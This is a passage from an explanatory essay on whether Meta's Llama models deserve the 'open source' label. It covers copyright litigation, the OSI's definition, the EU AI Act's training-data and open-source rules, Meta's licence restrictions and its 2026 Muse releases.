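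Meta won largely because of that last gap, so other authors with better evidence could win. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reported that the judge wrote that his ruling "does not stand for the proposition" that Meta's use was lawful.

The case also continues over how Meta got the books. Meta downloaded them with BitTorrent, a system in which users commonly upload pieces of a file to each other while they download it. According to MLex, a legal news service, the authors claim that Meta distributed their books this way, and in 2026 Chhabria let them add a claim that it helped other people infringe. In July 2026 he refused to let the authors appeal early against his ruling on the downloads, although he called the issue "a difficult one", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion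 to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026).

The authors' next brief is due on 11 December 2026, according to the schedule in AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, and Judge Chhabria will hear both sides' motions on 25 February 2027. The first trial over Meta's use of books will be in a related case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) gives the trial date as 3 May 2027. In October 2026, Chhabria took over another three lawsuits by authors.

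Even a court has had trouble finding out what training data Meta used. In September 2026, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and a federal judge in California called the idea that it had used no others "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Meta therefore has a legal reason to withhold information about its training data. Under the OSAID it would have to explain how it obtained the data, which is what the remaining claims are about. But it would not have to republish any books, because the definition allows for data that a developer can't legally share. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia model on a collection that included Books3, documented the contents, and passed the OSI's review. Despite Meta's legal risk, anyone who wants to study or rebuild Llama still needs the information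 that Meta withholds.

### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it, whether or not the company calls the model open source. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

The EU's official template for public summaries of training data covers the types and amounts of data and the main sources, including public datasets, licensed data and text from the web, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Companies must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They can give the amount of each type of data as a range. A newspaper could learn from such a summary that its site was a major source, but the summary would not contain enough detail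 to rebuild the dataset.

Meta has published a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for at least two of the models that followed Llama, Muse Spark and Muse Image. Both summaries date from July. It is unclear whether Meta has published one for any Llama model. All the Llama models came out before the duty took effect, and the Act gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

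The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project found 80 of these summaries from various providers and reported that information was often vague, incomplete or hard to find.

### Is the OSAID too weak or too strict?

Many free software advocates think the OSI conceded too much. They argue that people need all the data to understand and improve a model, and that an open source system should be reproducible from the original data and scripts. Some also criticized the drafting process, saying the OSI had chosen a biased group of volunteers and should not have used voting.

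The OSI replies that a rule requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while companies with closed models would keep training on everything else. Requiring developers to release their datasets could also push them into breaking copyright law, according to an article on All Things Open, a site about open source. The OSI also points out that groups that want stricter rules can add their own requirements.

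This reply is convincing for medical records but less so for web pages. The OSI concedes that a list of web addresses loses value as sites change or close. A developer who kept a copy of the pages will then have data that nobody else can get. The OSI also did not show that its substitute for the data works. When a participant in its forum asked for examples of people rebuilding a model from this kind of information, the answer was that the reviews would test the idea. But the reviewers only looked for documents, and often failed to find them. RedPajama is some evidence that a good description can be enough, but only for datasets made of public sources.

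Developers object that the standard is too strict for almost any leading model to meet. Most of the five that passed are research models, and none was among the most capable in 2024. Meta said that it and others in the industry disagreed with the definition, and that there is no single definition of open source AI.

The OSI had anticipated part of this objection, since its board insisted that real systems be able to meet the definition. Its reviewers also thought that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would need only new legal terms to qualify, so this much disclosure is feasible for fairly large models. A standard that excludes the most popular models may have little influence on them, but the OSI didn't loosen the Open Source Definition when the most popular commercial software of 1998 failed it.

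Open Future, a European think tank, takes a middle position in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). It considers the OSAID most useful for clarifying what is not open source AI, and the rules on sharing data unsettled.

Under the OSAID, developers can call model weights "Open Source weights" only if they also provide the training code and data information behind them. So even if Meta removed every restriction from the Llama licence, the OSI would not regard the models as open source AI without that material.

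## How does Meta defend the label, and does the defence hold?

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's fullest case for openness in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared Llama with Linux. Big technology companies once spent heavily on their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, but Linux overtook those versions because developers could modify it freely and run it cheaply. He expected AI to develop the same way.

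Much of Zuckerberg's letter is about what customers gain from holding their own copy of a model instead of using one that runs only on the supplier's servers. A bank, for example, can fine-tune Llama on its records without sending them to another company, and can keep using a version it has tested after the supplier releases a newer one. Zuckerberg also estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. His commercial reasons were that Meta didn't want to depend on a rival's platform, as it had with Apple's phones, and that it could afford to give models away because it didn't sell access to them.

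These are good reasons to release weights, but the bank would get the same benefits from a model under Apache 2.0. The letter doesn't discuss the user cap or the banned uses. Meta defended the label itself in October 2024, when it rejected the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). It said that there is no single definition of open source AI, that older definitions don't capture the complexity of current models, and that it would keep working to make AI accessible regardless of technical definitions.

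### No single definition

Meta is right that people use the term "open source" in different ways. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the company "the OGs of open source LLMs", so the site evidently counts Llama as open source. But ScanCode LicenseDB, an independent catalogue of licences, puts Meta's terms in the category "Proprietary Free" in its entry *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*.

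But people can disagree about exactly what a term covers and still agree that it excludes some things. Most of the argument over the OSAID was about training data, and hardly anyone on either side proposed that an open source licence could shut out the author's largest competitors.

The European Union has its own test for open-source models, which is a useful check because the EU has no stake in the Open Source Initiative's authority. Article 53 of the AI Act exempts open-source models from some of the duties for general-purpose models. To qualify, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't require developers to release the training data, so it requires much less disclosure than the OSAID.

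| Duty under the AI Act | Would Meta escape it if Llama qualified? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

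In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. Under the guidelines, a licence disqualifies a model if it limits the model to non-commercial or research use, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or imposes restrictions above a certain number of users. Llama's user cap is a restriction of the last kind.

The Commission was more sympathetic to Meta on safety. It accepted that a licence may restrict uses that pose a serious risk to the public, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A licence could therefore forbid using the model to design chemical weapons and still qualify as open source by the Commission's standard, though not under the Open Source Definition (OSD). A ban on all work with power grids would be harder to justify as proportionate.

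The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces these rules, and on its reading the user cap alone disqualifies Llama. Meta can't blame that result on the OSI or on an unrealistic demand for data.

The exemption would also be of limited use to Meta, because it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would lose the exemption under any licence.

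Llama 4 Scout activates only 17 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the limit. Maverick's is lower still. Both models could benefit, unless regulators also counted the compute for Behemoth, which Meta used to help train them.

### Do the use restrictions prevent harm?

Meta presents its list of banned uses as a safety measure. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with a commitment to "safe and fair use of its tools". This is a serious argument, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off an abusive customer, but a company that has released the weights can't take them back. The licence at least gives Meta legal grounds to act against misusers it can identify, and it shows careful companies which uses are banned.

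The policy got a public test in November 2024. Reuters reported, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), that six researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

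Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The first reply shows that the policy prohibited this use, but not that the policy had any effect. The researchers had described their work in a published paper, and Meta had no practical way to make them delete the weights.

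ChatBIT shows that the policy failed to stop people with ties to a foreign military from using Llama in a way Meta had expressly forbidden. One case can't show how many people the policy deterred, and it is unclear whether the tool was much use to anybody, since 100,000 records is a small dataset.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta made an exception to its ban on military uses, which had applied to everyone. It announced that US government agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama for defence and national security. The announcement is some evidence that the ban had mattered to Lockheed Martin, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Meta was apparently willing to exempt the same organisations that had obeyed the ban.

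The exception for the American government makes it hard to describe the ban on military use as a judgement that such use is too dangerous. Meta may have had good reasons to favour the American government over the Chinese one, but it is still choosing which armed forces may use the model, and a licence that meets the OSD would not let it do that.

In the July letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that large institutions with plenty of computing power can hold smaller bad actors in check. He also doubted that closed developers could keep their models from a hostile state, because weights fit on a portable drive and spies can steal them. This safety argument didn't rest on the policy either, and if he is right about hostile states, a list of forbidden uses adds little protection against the most dangerous users.

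Developers have other ways to discourage misuse. Stanford CRFM (2024) lists models released without any acceptable use policy, several of them under Apache 2.0. The developer of one model advised in its documentation against using it with the public "without further guardrails and user consent". Such advice doesn't take away anyone's rights. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, although people who hold the weights can undo that training.

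### Does it matter that the user cap affects so few companies?

A defender of Meta can point out that the few companies above the cap can usually train their own models or negotiate with Meta. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Llama to their cloud customers. On this view, the cap protects Meta from a few giants and does not affect anyone else, so refusing the label because of it would be pedantic.

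This is a fair account of the cap's practical effect. But the OSD protects even the smallest groups so that direct competitors can use and improve the same program without each other's consent. Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux depends on that freedom. IBM, Intel and Google have all contributed to Linux, and none of them could have shut out the others.

The argument also assumes that a developer will keep setting its thresholds high enough not to affect ordinary companies. Meta set a much lower threshold for a different model in October 2026.

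### What people want from an open model

Meta's most persuasive defence is that people can download Llama, change it and run it on their own machines, and that this is what they wanted from openness. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. The forum is named after Meta's first Llama model but now covers all open-weight models.

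The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 relevant to their questions. From these they picked heavily discussed threads to read closely. Their findings about openness and the reasons for adopting models come from 55 posts and their comments. One researcher labelled the material by theme, and the team discussed the results.

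Lee and colleagues found two broad attitudes. "Purists" wanted to protect the established meaning of open source, but they disagreed about what that meaning was. Some demanded the code and data needed to rebuild a model from scratch. Others concluded that open inference code was enough, because they compared weights to a program's icons, which traditional licences don't require anyone to supply.

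"Pragmatists" cared more about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone could afford to retrain it. Another thought Meta had upheld the "spirit" of open source. Members also said the commercial limits in restrictive licences were far above what an individual or a typical business would reach, which supports Meta's argument about the user cap.

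Running models locally had practical benefits. One member used a model in therapy work and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online service. Some complained that companies changed their online models without warning, which broke programs built on them. But running models locally didn't always save money. One member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run nonstop at full capacity for six years before it worked out cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

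Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more precise when they accuse companies of open-washing. The label didn't hide anything from the members they studied, who knew that Meta had withheld data and restricted its licence. Many of them accepted the trade-off.

Whether other users feel the same is much less certain. People join r/LocalLLaMA because they already want to run models at home, so the forum leaves out most of those who tried and gave up, or whose employer's lawyers refused permission. Threads with many comments probably contain more argument than usual. The researchers also didn't count how many members were purists or pragmatists, and they describe their sample inconsistently, as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The study is good evidence that informed users can value Llama without thinking it fully open source,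 but it can't show what most developers want, let alone what a company's lawyer assumes on reading "open source" in an announcement.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle the dispute, because the pragmatists' reasons are for welcoming Meta's release of the weights, which the term "open-weight" already describes. They would keep every benefit they listed if Meta stopped calling the models "open source".

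Some members also liked open models because they could remove the safety training. They shared "uncensored" versions for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. The freedom to modify Llama is therefore part of its appeal, but it also makes restrictions on its use harder to enforce.

### What Meta did in 2026

Meta changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. It did not release the weights and offered API access only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model even more closed than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

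The first model with public weights was the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, which Meta released under Apache 2.0 on 10 August. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open technology group OpenUK, welcomed the change and called the terms "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions" (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). She added that the model wasn't fully open source, because Meta had released the weights but not the training data or code.

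Meta's release of Glimmer, a small model, weakens the argument that Llama's restrictions are needed for safety. Glimmer scored 83.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, according to Hugging Face. Meta had reported 69.8 for Llama 4 Maverick, its best Llama model. One test can't show how dangerous a model is, and Glimmer has the advantage of working through problems step by step before it answers. Still, Meta lets anyone use the higher-scoring model for any purpose while keeping its restrictions on Llama.

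Then, on 15 October, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) describes the release as a reversal. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Before that week, he wrote, Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. Meta kept a more capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its executive Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

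For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote a new Muse Model License. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported these terms:

- Developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once it has passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months.
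- Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label.
- Nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

On those terms the licence fails the OSD. Hosting a model is a field of endeavour, and the last item repeats bans from the Llama policy. Excluding European users, as Meta did in the Llama 3.2 licence, would be a further breach.

The hosting term also affects smaller companies than the old user cap did. Suppose a small cloud company earns $15 million in one year by running models for other businesses, and $25 million in the next. It would have far too few users to need permission under Llama's cap, but the new licence would require it to have a separate agreement with Meta to keep selling the model. This weakens the claim that Meta's commercial restrictions affect only a few very large companies, although the new term doesn't change any Llama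 licence.

Meta's business has also changed since 2024, when Zuckerberg could say that giving models away cost Meta little because it didn't sell access to them. Meta now sells access, and charges a cent for each picture from its Muse Image model, for example. A company that hosts Muse Spark Open competes with that business. The revenue threshold is therefore easier to explain as commercial protection than as a safety measure, and Meta itself calls the conditions "limited commercial terms".

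The EU's rules may also have influenced Meta's choices. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the AI Act's exemption rewards a company for opening some models and closing others. That is plausible for Glimmer, since Apache 2.0 satisfies the licence condition, but doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because the Commission's guidelines disqualify models that require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Muse Spark Open may also be too large for the exemption, since with 42 billion active parameters it would cross the systemic-risk threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, the number Meta used for Scout.

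In October, Meta described Ice Cubes, an app it used for testing, as "open-source", but its own model only as "open-weight" (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Critics of the Llama label had asked for this distinction.

However, Meta also calls Glimmer "an open-weight model" on its developer site, even though Glimmer has an open source licence. The company therefore doesn't reserve the term for models with restrictions, and its wording shouldn't be read as a confession. Meta may simply have adopted the industry's usual term. It has shown that it can describe a restricted model accurately and still promote it, but it hasn't withdrawn the "open source" label from Llama.
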